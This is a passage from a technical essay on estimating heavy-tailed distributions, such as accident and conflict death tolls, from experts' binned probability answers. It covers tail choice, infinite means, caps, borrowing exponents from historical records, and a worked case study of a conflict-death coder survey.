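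To compute this, they replace the continuous range with a grid of up to 1,000 points, each with an unknown probability. These probabilities must be non-negative, sum to one, and sum to the stated figure within each bin. The mean is a weighted sum of them, and so is the probability of exceeding a given value. Finding the smallest and largest values of such a sum under these constraints is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Other beliefs, such as a single peak or a known most likely value, can be added as constraints.

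The smoothness condition limits the density's fourth derivative, which in effect limits how abruptly the curve's bending can change. The size of the limit is a choice, and Almuzara and colleagues use two. For the looser limit, they fit a generalised beta and a skew-normal to the respondent's answers, take whichever fits better, and allow any density no rougher than that one. For the stricter limit, they use the smallest value that still allows at least one density to match the answers.

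When a respondent puts probability in the open-ended bins, a smoothness limit does not bound the mean. The method therefore also keeps the density in those bins below an exponentially falling ceiling, set so that inflation or deflation of 38% has almost no density. An analyst could put the same kind of ceiling on the density of the logarithm of a death toll, which would be a power-law ceiling for the toll itself. The exponential's rate would be the power law's tail exponent, and it would have to be above 1 to guarantee a finite mean.

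They applied the method to the 140,942 household answers about inflation described earlier, which the New York Fed collected between June 2013 and June 2024. With no assumption about the shape, one respondent's expected inflation could be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.4%. The looser smoothness limit narrows that to between 2.13% and 2.39%. The generalised beta gives 2.42%, slightly above that range.

The generalised beta's mean lay inside the bounds for 71.5% of respondents under the looser limit, but for only 11.9% under the stricter one. A curve that matched the stated probabilities exactly and was no rougher than the limit allowed would have its mean inside the bounds by definition. So for the 28.5% outside the bounds under the looser limit, the fitted curve either missed some of the stated probabilities or was rougher than that limit allowed.

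The 11.9% is less damning than it looks, because the stricter limit admits only the smoothest densities that match the answers, and there is no reason to think people's beliefs are that smooth. Even so, the stricter limit left bounds up to 2.6 percentage points wide for some respondents. The looser limit is the fairer test, and more than a quarter of the means from the most popular method failed it. Neither figure shows which mean was closer to what the respondent believed, because nobody observed that.

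### A test where the truth is known

Income statistics are a case where the true values are known. For each county, the US Census Bureau publishes the number of households in each of 16 income ranges, the highest of which is $200,000 or more. It also publishes the county's mean income and Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, both calculated from exact incomes. *Better estimates from binned income data* (von Hippel, Hunter and Drown, 2017) estimated the Gini coefficient of all 3,221 counties from the ranges alone and compared the results with the published figures.

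They tried three approaches. The first placed every household at the midpoint of its range, with a special value for the top range. The second fitted up to ten standard families, including the lognormal and gamma. The third joined the points of the CDF with either straight lines or a monotone cubic spline.

| Method | Average error | Typical size of error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | −2% | 4% | 4 seconds |
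| Standard families | −3% | 4% | 4.5 hours |
| CDF joined by straight lines | 0% | 3% | 40 seconds |
| CDF joined by a monotone cubic | −1% | 3% | 2 minutes |

Joining the points was slightly more accurate than fitting standard distribution families, and far faster. The researchers were surprised that the smoother curve did no better than straight lines, even though straight lines produce sudden jumps in the density. They suspect that a curve forced through every point fits random variation in the sample.

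The result only partly carries over to expert surveys. Sixteen ranges leave little room for error between points, whereas the example expert's four thresholds span a factor of 1,000. von Hippel and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that standard families can do better with fewer than eight ranges because they are smooth. The even spread did very well on incomes, but its estimate of the example expert's P(N≥30) differs markedly from those of the other methods. For a survey with five bins, I would still draw the lines, but on log axes.

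Adjusting the top range so that the overall mean matched the published one improved the estimates much more. It cut the typical error of the straight-line method from 3% to 1%, and that of the midpoint method from 4% to 2%. Nantucket, the richest county in the country, illustrates why. About 14% of its households are in the open range, and every method that did not use the published mean underestimated its Gini coefficient, by 12% to 20%. The straight-line method put the Gini coefficient at 0.438 without the mean and 0.537 with it, against a published value of 0.547.

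The same method works with a reliable mean, perhaps from long records of similar accidents. Suppose the mean is 100 deaths a year. With log-log lines, the closed bins account for about 30 of them, so the 2% of years with 1,000 or more deaths must account for the other 70, an average of about 3,500 deaths in each such year. A power-law tail starting at 1,000 has that average if its exponent is 1.4. With the even spread, the closed bins account for 56 deaths, the average in the top bin is only about 2,200, and the exponent is 1.8. Once the mean is fixed, the choice of curve between the thresholds therefore affects the tail.

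Without a known mean, software has to make an assumption about the top bin. The R package *binsmooth*, by von Hippel and colleagues, temporarily ends that bin at twice its lower limit, computes the mean, and then shapes the open tail to match that mean. This is a rough but tolerable guess for incomes above $200,000. For the example expert's bins, the same rule would end the top bin at 2,000 deaths and set the mean at about 86 deaths, a figure based on the factor of two rather than on anything the expert knows about accidents.

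## Choosing the tail above the highest threshold asked

The example expert's highest threshold was 1,000 deaths. Any probability for a bigger disaster therefore depends on the tail the analyst chooses, which is the rule for how fast P(N≥n) shrinks as n grows past 1,000.

### How fast a tail can shrink

A thin tail shrinks at least as fast as an exponential,

P(N≥n) = C e^(−n/s),

where C is a constant and every additional s deaths divides the probability by the same factor, about 2.7. Thin tails suit totals made up of many small, independent contributions. An exponential through the expert's last two answers has an s of about 559 deaths, and it puts the chance of 10,000 or more deaths at about two in a billion. Few experts who think 1,000 deaths has a one-in-fifty chance would accept that.

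The lognormal shrinks more slowly than any exponential. So does the Weibull, or stretched exponential, when its parameter β is below 1:

P(N≥n) = e^(−(n/s)^β).

Both still shrink faster than any power of n, so their means are finite.

The power law from the last section shrinks more slowly still:

P(N≥n) = C n^(−α),

where α is the tail exponent. Each tenfold increase in the toll divides the probability by 10^α, however large the toll already is. The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less because the mean of a count equals the sum of P(N≥n) over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that sum then grows without limit.

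Published exponents are easy to misread because some researchers report the tail exponent α, some report the density exponent α + 1, and others report the shape parameter ξ = 1/α. A tail exponent of 1.4, a density exponent of 2.4 and a shape parameter of 0.71 all describe the same tail.

### Why two answers cannot identify the tail

The generalised Pareto distribution, which earlier supplied a model for whole counts, covers most of these cases with one formula. Above a threshold u it is

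P(N≥n) = P(N≥u) × (1 + ξ(n−u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale. A positive ξ gives a power law with tail exponent 1/ξ, a ξ of zero gives an exponential, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a finite value. Boulin and Haufs (2025), in *Extrapolating into the Extremes with Minimum Distance Estimation*, use it to estimate the chance of extreme rainfall. They rely on a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, which shows that the excess over a sufficiently high threshold approximately follows this formula for a large class of distributions. Rounding down to whole deaths does no harm, since Ahmad and Hussain prove for an extended version of the formula that it leaves the tail exponent unchanged.

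The theorem does not supply ξ, and it does not tell the analyst whether 100 or 1,000 deaths is a high enough threshold. The expert's answers cannot supply ξ either. With u = 100, the two highest answers require only that a fifth of the tolls that reach 100 also reach 1,000. Every value of ξ can satisfy that exactly, with

σ = 900ξ / (5^ξ − 1).

With a ξ of 0.5, the chance of 100,000 or more deaths is then one in 190,000. With a ξ of 1 it is one in 4,450, and with a ξ of 2 it is one in 516. The answers at 1 and 10 deaths help only if the analyst assumes, as in the lognormal fit, that one formula covers both small accidents and catastrophes.

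The table extends the example with five different tails. Each tail passes through the answers at 100 and 1,000, and the four-term metalog also passes through the other two. To make the means comparable, all five use straight lines on log-log axes below 1,000 deaths.

| Tail above 1,000 deaths | P(N≥10,000) | P(N≥100,000) | P(N≥1,000,000) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.000000002 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 62 |
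| Weibull (β = 0.23) | 0.0013 | 0.000012 | 0.000000005 | 107 |
| Lognormal | 0.0024 | 0.00016 | 0.000006 | 184 |
| Metalog for log deaths | 0.0029 | 0.00040 | 0.00005 | infinite |
| Power law (α = 0.70) | 0.0040 | 0.00080 | 0.00016 | infinite |

The lognormal's mean is 184 here, not 187, because the curve below 1,000 is different. Even without the exponential, the estimates differ by a factor of 3 at 10,000 deaths, 64 at 100,000 and about 34,000 at a million. The Weibull and the power law both fit the expert's answers, but the Weibull gives a million deaths a probability of one in 200 million and the power law gives one in 6,250.

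### What a threshold probability says about the size of the loss

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the contribution of large outcomes to the mean into two terms. For a count, and a threshold K, the formula is

contribution = K × P(N≥K) + the sum of P(N≥n) over all n above K.

For the example expert and K = 1,000, the first term is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 deaths. The second term is about 11 deaths with the exponential tail, 57 with the Weibull, 134 with the lognormal and infinite with the power law. Taleb and colleagues conclude that skill at predicting the probability of exceeding a threshold gives "no information" on the expected loss above it.

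They were replying to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), whose *False Dichotomy Alert* defends forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give accurate probabilities, and argues that such probabilities can be informative about tail risk. The formula supports a position between the two, because a stated probability puts a lower bound on the mean but no upper bound. A tournament that scored experts only on whether tolls passed 1,000 would not distinguish an expert whose tail has a mean of 107 from one whose tail has no finite mean.

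### Infinite means

If the mean is infinite, the average toll over many years would keep growing as the record lengthened, because ever larger disasters would keep occurring and dominating the total. The number of deaths would still be finite.

Simulation hides this problem, because any finite number of simulated years has a finite average. With the power-law tail, a toll above 2 million deaths occurs about once in 10,000 simulated years, and one above 1.4 billion occurs once in a million. The average over 10,000 years therefore looks reasonable, but the average over a million years is much larger. An easy check is to double the length of the run several times and see whether the average settles, though a slowly growing average can look settled for a while.

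*Infinite-mean models in risk management* points out that expected shortfall, a standard risk measure that averages the loss in the worst cases, can also be infinite when the mean is infinite, so its meaning as a capital reserve is unclear.

Researchers face the same problem with income data when the top bin has no upper limit. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate the tail exponent from the top two bins, and for the example expert their formula gives ln(0.10/0.02)/ln 10 = 0.70, the power law in the table. A Pareto distribution with that exponent has no finite mean, so they represent the bin by its harmonic mean, 1,000 × (1 + 1/α), which is finite for any positive exponent. That would put the top bin at about 2,430 deaths and the overall mean at 79. The harmonic mean is stable and works tolerably for estimating inequality, but it gives little weight to the largest values, so it is unsuitable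 for an insurer who has to pay for every death.

### Caps

A cap on the count, such as the world's population, makes the mean finite. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, note that the loss on a loan cannot exceed the loan's value and that an earthquake's energy limits its damage. For an accident, the number of people within reach is a tighter cap than the world's population. If the count is a yearly total, the cap has to allow for more than one accident.

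The analyst also has to decide what to do with the probability that the uncapped tail places above the cap. Deleting it and scaling up the rest of the tail makes sense if accidents that large cannot happen. Moving it onto the cap makes sense if accidents that severe can happen but there are no more people left to kill. Taleb and Cirillo object that either rule produces a "cliff", an abrupt change at the cap, and propose a smooth alternative in three steps.

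First, they transform each toll Y, with H as the cap and L as the lower end of the tail:

Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

This leaves tolls far below the cap almost unchanged and stretches those near it towards infinity, so Z has no upper limit. Second, they fit a generalised Pareto tail to Z. Third, they transform back and compute the mean of Y, which they call the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data:

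mean above L = L + (H − L) e^k k^α Γ(1−α, k), with k = ασ/H.

Here Γ(·,·) is the upper incomplete gamma function, which most statistical software provides. For a pure power law starting at L = 1,000, ασ = 1,000, so k = 1,000/H. The table applies all three rules to the example's power law and shows the overall mean in each cell.

| Cap on deaths | Delete and rescale | Smooth transformation | Move onto the cap |
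|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 | 104 | 117 |
| 1 million | 358 | 461 | 515 |
| 8 billion | 5,540 | 7,120 | 7,940 |

Taleb and Cirillo write that truncation gives a higher mean than their method when the exponent is below 1. In this example, truncation gives a lower mean under every cap.

The choice of cap matters far more than the choice of rule. With an exponent below 1, the mean grows roughly in proportion to the cap raised to the power 1 − α, so most of it comes from tolls near the cap. About 2,400 of the 7,940 expected deaths in the bottom right cell come from a one-in-3.3-million chance that the accident kills everyone on Earth. That is implausible for an industrial accident, so the world's population is a poor choice of cap even though it is certainly high enough. With a lighter tail, the cap hardly matters. Moving the lognormal's probability above one million onto a cap of one million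 lowers its mean only from 184 to 175.

The world's population is a more reasonable cap for wars. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 that caused more than 3,000 casualties. After scaling the tolls to the modern population, they found a tail exponent of about 0.63 for conflicts above 145,000 casualties. With a cap of 7.2 billion, the shadow mean of those conflicts was 36.9 million, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. Raising the cap by a quarter, to 9 billion, increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million, so an error of that size in the cap is acceptable, though an error of a factor of a thousand is not.

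### Taking the exponent from historical records

An expert on accidents may have useful views about how often a toll passes 1,000 but little idea of α. Historical records can supply α, because it depends only on the relative sizes of large events. The expert's 2% still sets how often large events happen.

In the largest study of this kind, *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether an attack as large as September 11 was surprising, given the record of smaller ones. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people, from a record of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The next largest killed about 500. They then drew 10,000 random resamples of the data. For each resample, they fitted a tail to the attacks that killed at least 10 people and computed the chance that at least one attack in the period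 would have killed 2,749 or more.

| Tail fitted | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

The power law had a tail exponent of 1.4. Likelihood tests could not distinguish it from the other two, even with thousands of attacks on record, so data may not settle the choice of family. But the three answers differ by less than a factor of three, because the fits only had to extrapolate about five times beyond the second-largest attack. By contrast, going from the example expert's 1,000 deaths to 100,000 is a hundredfold extrapolation.

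The starting point of the tail matters too. When Clauset and Woodard re-estimated it in each resample, about 15% of the fits started at 4 or 5 deaths and had a heavier tail, with an exponent of about 1.2. The overall chance rose to 35%, and the interval widened to 18–67%. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in records from Padova, where most shape estimates changed noticeably from one threshold to the next. Maximum likelihood estimates of the level reached once in 100 years were much steadier than the shape estimates they were based on.

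Published records often give only the number of events in each size range. Virkar and Clauset (2014), in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data*, show how to estimate the exponent from such counts. In general a computer has to search for the value that makes the counts most likely. If each bin is c times as wide as the one below, there is a formula. Number the bins 0, 1, 2 and so on from the lowest one in the tail, and let m be the average bin number of the events. Then

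α = log_c(1 + 1/m).

Suppose records list 100 accidents that killed at least 100 people, of which 92 killed 100–999 and 8 killed 1,000–9,999. With c = 10, m is 0.08 and α is log₁₀(13.5) = 1.13. Their formula gives a standard error of 0.15. The true exponent could easily be a little below 1, so a hundred large accidents would not be enough to establish that the mean is finite. Using exact tolls instead of bins would reduce the standard error only to about 0.11.

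Virkar and Clauset warn against the older method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the counts. On 10,000 simulated values with a known exponent, every log-log regression gave a biased estimate, sometimes a badly biased one, while maximum likelihood was accurate. Their warning does not apply to the log-log lines in the last section, which connect an expert's answers and do not estimate anything from a sample.

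### Which records to borrow from

The example expert's count is a yearly total, while such records usually list single events. This matters little with a power-law tail, because one event almost always causes most of the deaths in a year with an enormous toll, so the yearly total has the same exponent. The result depends heavily on which records are used. The next table extends the tail from the expert's 2% at 1,000 deaths using four borrowed exponents, all converted to the tail exponent α.

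| Records | Tail exponent | P(N≥100,000) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, all | 1.4 | 0.00003 | 100 |
| Terrorist attacks, international only | 0.93 | 0.0003 | infinite |
| Wars | 0.67 | 0.0009 | infinite |
| Pandemics | 0.62 | 0.0012 | infinite |

The first two rows come from the same database. Clauset and Woodard found a much heavier tail among the 12% of attacks in which attackers and targets came from different countries. An analyst could therefore find a respectable source for a finite or an infinite mean, whichever they wanted. To avoid this, the analyst should choose records with a similar mechanism before computing the result. Chemical releases, for example, differ in mechanism from pandemics, which spread from victim to victim.

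The pandemic exponent is also the least certain number in the table. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) uses 72 events since 429 BC, of which only about 25 exceeded its threshold of 200,000 deaths. Its estimate of ξ is 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Two standard errors either way give tail exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7, and the mean is finite for those above 1. Cirillo and Taleb's war estimate rests on 331 conflicts and is firmer. When they repeatedly removed up to a tenth of these conflicts at random, ξ stayed above 1 more than 99% of the time.

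An exponent from a small sample also causes a bias if the analyst treats it as exact. Johnston (2025), in *Bayesian estimation of extreme quantiles and the exceedance distribution for Paretian tails*, shows that levels computed this way are exceeded too often. With 50 observations, a level meant to be exceeded once in the next 100 is exceeded 1.22 times on average. Johnston's remedy is to average over the possible exponents. For a power law above u, with an exponent α estimated from m events, the averaged tail is

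P(N≥n) = P(N≥u) × (1 + α ln(n/u)/m)^(−m).

If the exponent of 1.4 had been estimated from only 25 events, averaging over its uncertainty would double the example's P(N≥100,000) from 0.00003 to 0.00006. The real estimate used about a thousand attacks, so the correction is about 2%. Averaging always gives some weight to exponents below 1, which makes the tail's mean infinite, so a finite mean requires a cap on N.

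If the expert has a view about the tail, the analyst can combine it with the records. *Combined Tail Estimation Using Censored Data and Expert Information* (2019) uses a weighted average of 1/α from the data and 1/α from the expert, giving the data more weight when more of the records are complete. With equal weights, the terrorism exponent of 1.4 and the 0.70 implied by the expert's last two answers combine to about 0.93. This treats the 0.70 as the expert's opinion about catastrophes, though it comes only from answers about tolls of 100 and 1,000.

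### When past events come from a different process

Past records are a guide to the tail only if future events arise in much the same way. Clauset and Woodard treat attacks as independent draws from an unchanging distribution, but concede that technology, population and geopolitics probably change it in the long run. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that the published discussion of their work questioned this assumption and how they modelled extremes.

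Part of this objection concerns how often events happen, which strongly affects Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012–2021. Under the power law, the chance of another attack on that scale was 12% if there were about 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% with 2,000 and 94% with 10,000. An analyst who borrows only the exponent avoids this problem, because the expert supplies the frequency and can take recent changes into account.

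The remaining assumption is that the relative sizes of large events stay the same, and there is some evidence for it. Clauset and Woodard report that the power-law pattern persisted over 40 years of changes in weapons, organisations and world politics, although the exponent changed somewhat. Using only the attacks up to 1998 also gave a similar probability for an event the size of September 11.

But a change could raise or lower the exponent. Better evacuation could raise it by making it rare for a large accident to become a huge one. Cirillo and Taleb argue that for wars the danger is a lower exponent, since a modern conflict could reach Australia and one involving ancient Rome could not. For a new technology there may be no relevant record. If a chemical plant's design has never had a major accident and its worst failure works differently from those of older plants, their accident records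 are of little help in choosing its exponent.

The expert is the best person to judge whether the largest past events could happen today, and whether something worse could happen now that could not have happened then. If the expert describes a specific new mechanism, the analyst can ask for its probability separately and add it to the tail borrowed from past events.

### What to do in practice

Asking the expert one more question is the most useful step. If the example expert also gave a probability for a threshold of 10,000 deaths, the generalised Pareto formula could pass through three answers, at 100, 1,000 and 10,000, which would determine ξ.

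| Expert's answer for 10,000 or more | Tail exponent | P(N≥100,000) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.47 | 0.00004 | 113 |
| 0.2% | 1.06 | 0.00018 | 450 |
| 0.3% | 0.84 | 0.0004 | infinite |
| 0.4% | 0.70 | 0.0008 | infinite |

A tenth of a percentage point separates a finite mean from an infinite one, and few people can judge probabilities that finely. It is better to ask, "If at least 1,000 people die, what is the chance that at least 10,000 do?" The four rows then correspond to answers of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, which are easier for an expert to think about. An extra answer narrows the range of possible tails but does not settle which one is right. In *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, normal, t and Cauchy curves all remained compatible with an expert's quartiles and 10th and 90th percentiles, once the calculation allowed the stated percentiles to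 be off by 2.5 points.

If the analyst borrows the exponent, the report should name the records and give the number of events behind the estimate and its standard error, so that a reader who prefers other records can redo the calculation. The analyst should also show the expert the result. An expert who learns that their answers now imply a one-in-1,250 chance of 100,000 deaths may well say that this is far too high, which would be new information about the tail.

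The analyst should then report results from at least two tails consistent with the evidence. For the example, the 99.9th percentile is about 12,000 deaths with the Weibull, 22,000 with the lognormal and 73,000 with the power law. This range is wide, but it accurately reflects what four answers support. If the decision would be the same at both ends, the choice of tail does not matter.

A mean should not be given when the plausible exponents include values near or below 1 and there is no defensible cap. A different quantity may serve the user just as well. If the insurer's contract pays for at most 10,000 deaths a year, the insurer needs the mean of the toll counted only up to 10,000. That mean is about 93 with the Weibull tail, 103 with the lognormal and 117 with the power law. The figure that sets the premium therefore varies by about a quarter across the three tails, even though the power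 law has no finite mean without the limit.

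## A full case: how many people really died in reported conflict events

The survey of war-death coders mentioned earlier combines most of the problems covered so far: answers in bins, one especially likely value, an open top bin, and recorded tolls that the survey did not ask about. Vesco and colleagues printed their coefficients, so readers can repeat the last steps with a calculator and see which results come from the coders and which from the method. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint of the study, which appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2026.

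The Uppsala Conflict Data Program gives each violent event a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths. The estimates tend to be low by design, because when reports disagree and none is clearly more reliable, the program uses the lower figure, as Pettersson (2026) explains in *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook*. The range from low to high is not a probability interval. For about three-quarters of the 293,658 events in the preprint's tabulation, the coders had a single estimate, so low, best and high are the same number, even if the report behind it is unreliable. The researchers wanted a distribution for the true toll, N, of any event the program has recorded.

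### The survey

The study began with a workshop for 15 coders, most of whom had two to five years of experience. They settled what the questions meant, tried out the questionnaire, and picked the 19 recorded tolls that mattered most in their coding rules. Thirteen coders then filled in the online survey in May and June 2023, with instructions not to consult each other.

Each coder named the countries with the best and worst information among those they had coded, and the toll questions covered both. The questions also covered three types of violence: state-based (at least one side is a government), non-state (two organised groups) and one-sided (attacks on civilians).

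For each bin, the coder dragged a slider along a scale with five labelled zones, from "extremely unlikely" (0–10%) to "extremely likely" (90–100%). The slider values did not have to add up to 100, because the researchers rescaled them afterwards. If a coder set one bin at 90, another at 30 and the other five at 2 each, the total would be 130, and the rescaled probabilities would be 69% for the first bin, 23% for the second and 1.5% for each of the others.

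This is easy for people who don't work with probabilities, but it records small probabilities imprecisely. A coder who thinks a bin has a 1-in-1,000 chance and one who thinks it has a 1-in-20 chance both choose the lowest zone, and rescaling then changes both answers by an amount that depends on the other sliders.

### Stage one: a curve for every answer

In the first stage, the researchers fitted 20 kinds of distribution to each coder's answer for each recorded toll. They used five families (normal, lognormal, Gumbel, negative binomial and Poisson), each in its plain form, with a point mass at the recorded toll, with a shift along the axis, and with both changes.

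The Gumbel is a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper side. Its CDF is

F(x) = exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)),

where μ is the location of the peak and β sets the width. In the version with a point mass, w is the probability that sits on the recorded toll.

The researchers measured misfit by summing the absolute differences in probability over all bins, which they call the Binned Absolute Difference. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no overlap. Probability in the wrong bin counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus, so half the score is the share of probability in the wrong bins. Absolute differences are awkward for search methods that follow slopes, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best-fitting parameter values from a pool of candidates and varies them to make the next pool. They ran it for 100 rounds.

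### Stage two: tolls nobody asked about

To cover tolls outside the 19, the researchers then ran regressions that predict the fitted parameters from the recorded toll, y. With L = ln(y + 1), the equations for state-based violence are

- ln(μ + 1) = 0.592 + 0.933L
- ln β = −0.307 + 0.831L
- ln(w/(1 − w)) = −0.095 − 0.051L

Ten recorded tolls have an extra adjustment in each equation because coders use these numbers in place of vague words. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) lists them: "a couple" becomes 2, "many" 3, "over a dozen" 13, "a score" 20, "dozens" 24, "scores" 40, "over a hundred" 101, "hundreds" 200, "over a thousand" 1,001 and "thousands" 2,000.

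To test each version, the researchers left out one coder at a time, predicted that coder's answers from everyone else's, and took the median score.

| Best version of each family | State-based | Non-state | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel with point mass | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Normal with point mass | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Lognormal with point mass | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Best family without point mass | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

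A score of 0.62 means that about 31% of the probability was in the wrong bins. Much of this error may come from disagreement between coders. The same predicted curve is used for all 13 of them, so if they disagree, even the best single curve will be some distance from most of them. The score does not separate this error from the error caused by a bad choice of curve.

The best state-based version also let w depend on the quality of information in the country. The researchers dropped that variable so that users would not have to rate every event. This raised the median score only from 0.62 to 0.63. The equations above are for this simpler version.

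### Why the point mass mattered and the Gumbel barely did

Every distribution family did far better with a point mass than without one. The coder in the preprint's example gave 64% to a true toll of exactly 13 when the program had recorded 13. A smooth curve can match that answer if it is narrow enough. A normal centred on 13 with a standard deviation of 0.55 scores about 0.13 against this coder's bins, which is a good fit, but it puts nearly all the probability in the 14–24 bin on 14.

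In stage two, however, the same narrow curve would score about 1.3 if the regression predicted a centre of 14 instead of 13. Even for a recorded toll of 10,000, the regression would have to place the centre within about half a death. A point mass avoids this problem because it is always at the recorded toll, so the regression only has to predict its size. The plain curves' sensitivity to the centre is probably the main reason they scored around 1.

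The evidence for choosing the Gumbel over the normal is much weaker. The Gumbel's lead is 0.03 for state-based violence, or 1.5% of the probability, and the researchers call the differences between families relatively small. They used the median score because a few answers had extreme scores, and they report that the mean gives nearly the same results. But on the mean, the two families tie at 0.69 for state-based violence, and the normal is slightly ahead (0.65 against 0.66) when all types are pooled. A lopsided curve suits people who think the program undercounts, but the scores alone would not rule out a normal.

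### A recorded toll of 37

The unsurveyed toll of 37 shows what stage two adds. L is ln 38, or 3.638, and the equations give

- μ = e^3.986 − 1 ≈ 52.8
- β = e^2.716 ≈ 15.1
- w ≈ 0.43

The mean of a Gumbel is μ + 0.577β, which is about 61.6 here. The overall mean is then 0.43 × 37 + 0.57 × 61.6 ≈ 51 deaths, or 38% more than the program recorded. The distribution gives a 43% chance that exactly 37 people died, a 3% chance that fewer did, and a 54% chance that more did. The median is about 42 and the 95th percentile about 89.

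The answers at 24 and 40 don't influence the regression line, although relying on them seemed fairly safe earlier. Both tolls are translated from words, and each has its own adjustment in the regression, which absorbs the average of the answers for that toll. The line depends only on the nine ordinary tolls in the survey: 0, 1, 47, 100, 201, 1,000, 2,001, 10,000 and 100,000. The nearest evidence for 37 is therefore at 1 and 47.

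The adjustments also produce odd jumps between neighbouring tolls:

| Recorded toll | Usual wording behind it | Mean true toll in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "many" | 4.3 |
| 4 | a count | 6.6 |
| 13 | "over a dozen" | 14.2 |
| 14 | a count | 20.5 |
| 24 | "dozens" | 23.3 |
| 25 | a count | 35.3 |
| 40 | "scores" | 43.1 |
| 41 | a count | 56.2 |

An event with 40 recorded deaths thus has a lower expected toll than one with 37. Vesco and colleagues interpret the adjustments as reflecting a belief that vague numbers are less prone to undercounting, and suggest that the press sometimes exaggerates when it writes "dozens". That could explain a lower mean, but not why the curve for 24 is so narrow. That curve gives only a one-in-6,000 chance of more than 40 deaths, even though the codebook takes "dozens" to mean at least two dozen.

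Stage one may cause this. The score ignores where in a bin the probability lies, so a narrow curve that puts all its probability just above 24 can fit as well as a wide one that fills the next bin. When several parameter values fit about equally well, the algorithm picks one almost arbitrarily, and the regression then treats that value as data.

The model also reverses the relative precision of recorded tolls of 3 and 4. Under the coding convention described earlier, a recorded 4 is more precise than a recorded 3, but the model's β is 1.8 for a toll of 3 and 2.8 for a toll of 4. The survey did not ask about 4, so the curve for 4 comes from the general line, which does not account for that convention.

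The program's public data do not show which tolls came from vague words, so the model gives the same distribution to an event with 24 named victims and an event with "dozens" of dead. The coders may well have given probabilities for a mixture of the two, but a user who knows which kind of report an event came from should not rely on the model for that event.

### Why the largest tolls shrink

Above about 23,000 recorded deaths, the model's mean is lower than the recorded toll. The preprint describes this as slight over-reporting. It follows from the slopes in the regression. For large tolls, the 1s in the equations hardly matter, and dividing the Gumbel's mean by the recorded toll gives approximately

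1.81 × y^(−0.067) + 0.425 × y^(−0.169).

Both slopes are below 1, so the exponents, 0.933 − 1 and 0.831 − 1, are negative. Both terms therefore shrink as y grows, and the ratio falls to 1 at y = 23,000 and below 1 after that.

| Recorded toll | Mean true toll in the model | Chance that the true toll is lower than recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 3% |
| 100 | 131 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 10,400 | 27% |
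| 23,000 | 23,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 93,100 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 833,000 | 68% |

The last row extrapolates to ten times the highest toll in the survey. If the program recorded a million deaths in one event, the model would subtract about 167,000, although no coder assessed a toll that high. The cut would keep growing with the toll because the model uses a straight line with a slope below 1.

The crossing point is also sensitive to small changes in the fit, and the only surveyed tolls near it are 10,000 and 100,000. If the slope for μ were 0.943 instead of 0.933, with the line still passing through the middle of the data, the crossing would move to about 44,000. At 0.923 it would be about 13,000. A curve that bends, or one whose slope is fixed at 1 above some toll, might fit the surveyed answers nearly as well but would behave very differently at a million.

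It is less clear whether coders think that huge tolls are too high. They may, since a report of 100,000 deaths is often a round figure from one of the warring parties. But Pettersson writes that the true figure is "very unlikely" to be below the program's best estimate for yearly totals. The preprint is inconsistent on this point. According to its results section, tolls above 23,000 are over-reported, but according to its conclusion, tolls are under-reported "especially at very low and very high levels".

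A user with an event of this size should rely on the coders' own answers at 10,000 and 100,000 instead of the line.

### The missing tail

Readers can compare the example coder's answer for a recorded toll of 13 with the model's distribution for that toll. The model's figures use rounding to the nearest whole number.

| True toll | Coder | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | practically 0 |
| 1–3 | 0.02 | 0.000005 |
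| 4–12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 13 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 14–24 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 25–50 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| More than 50 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |

The score here is about 0.21, much better than the median. Yet the coder put the chance of a true toll above 50 at 1 in 100, while under the model it is about 1 in 23,000. The model's 99th percentile is 28 deaths.

The main cause is the Gumbel's upper tail, which shrinks exponentially. With a β of about 4, the probability falls by a factor of ten for every 9 additional deaths. The candidates included the lognormal, which has a heavier tail, but a heavier tail could barely improve the score. Matching the top bin perfectly would have improved this coder's score by at most 0.02, and typical scores are around 0.6.

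Stage two can thin the tail further, because it averages the logarithm of β across coders. For example, two coders might both centre their curves on 13, one with a β of 2 and the other with a β of 18. The chance of more than 50 deaths is practically zero for the first and 12% for the second, an average of 6%. The regression would predict a β of 6, the geometric mean, which gives a chance of 0.2%, so the coder who worries about large errors has almost no effect on the tail.

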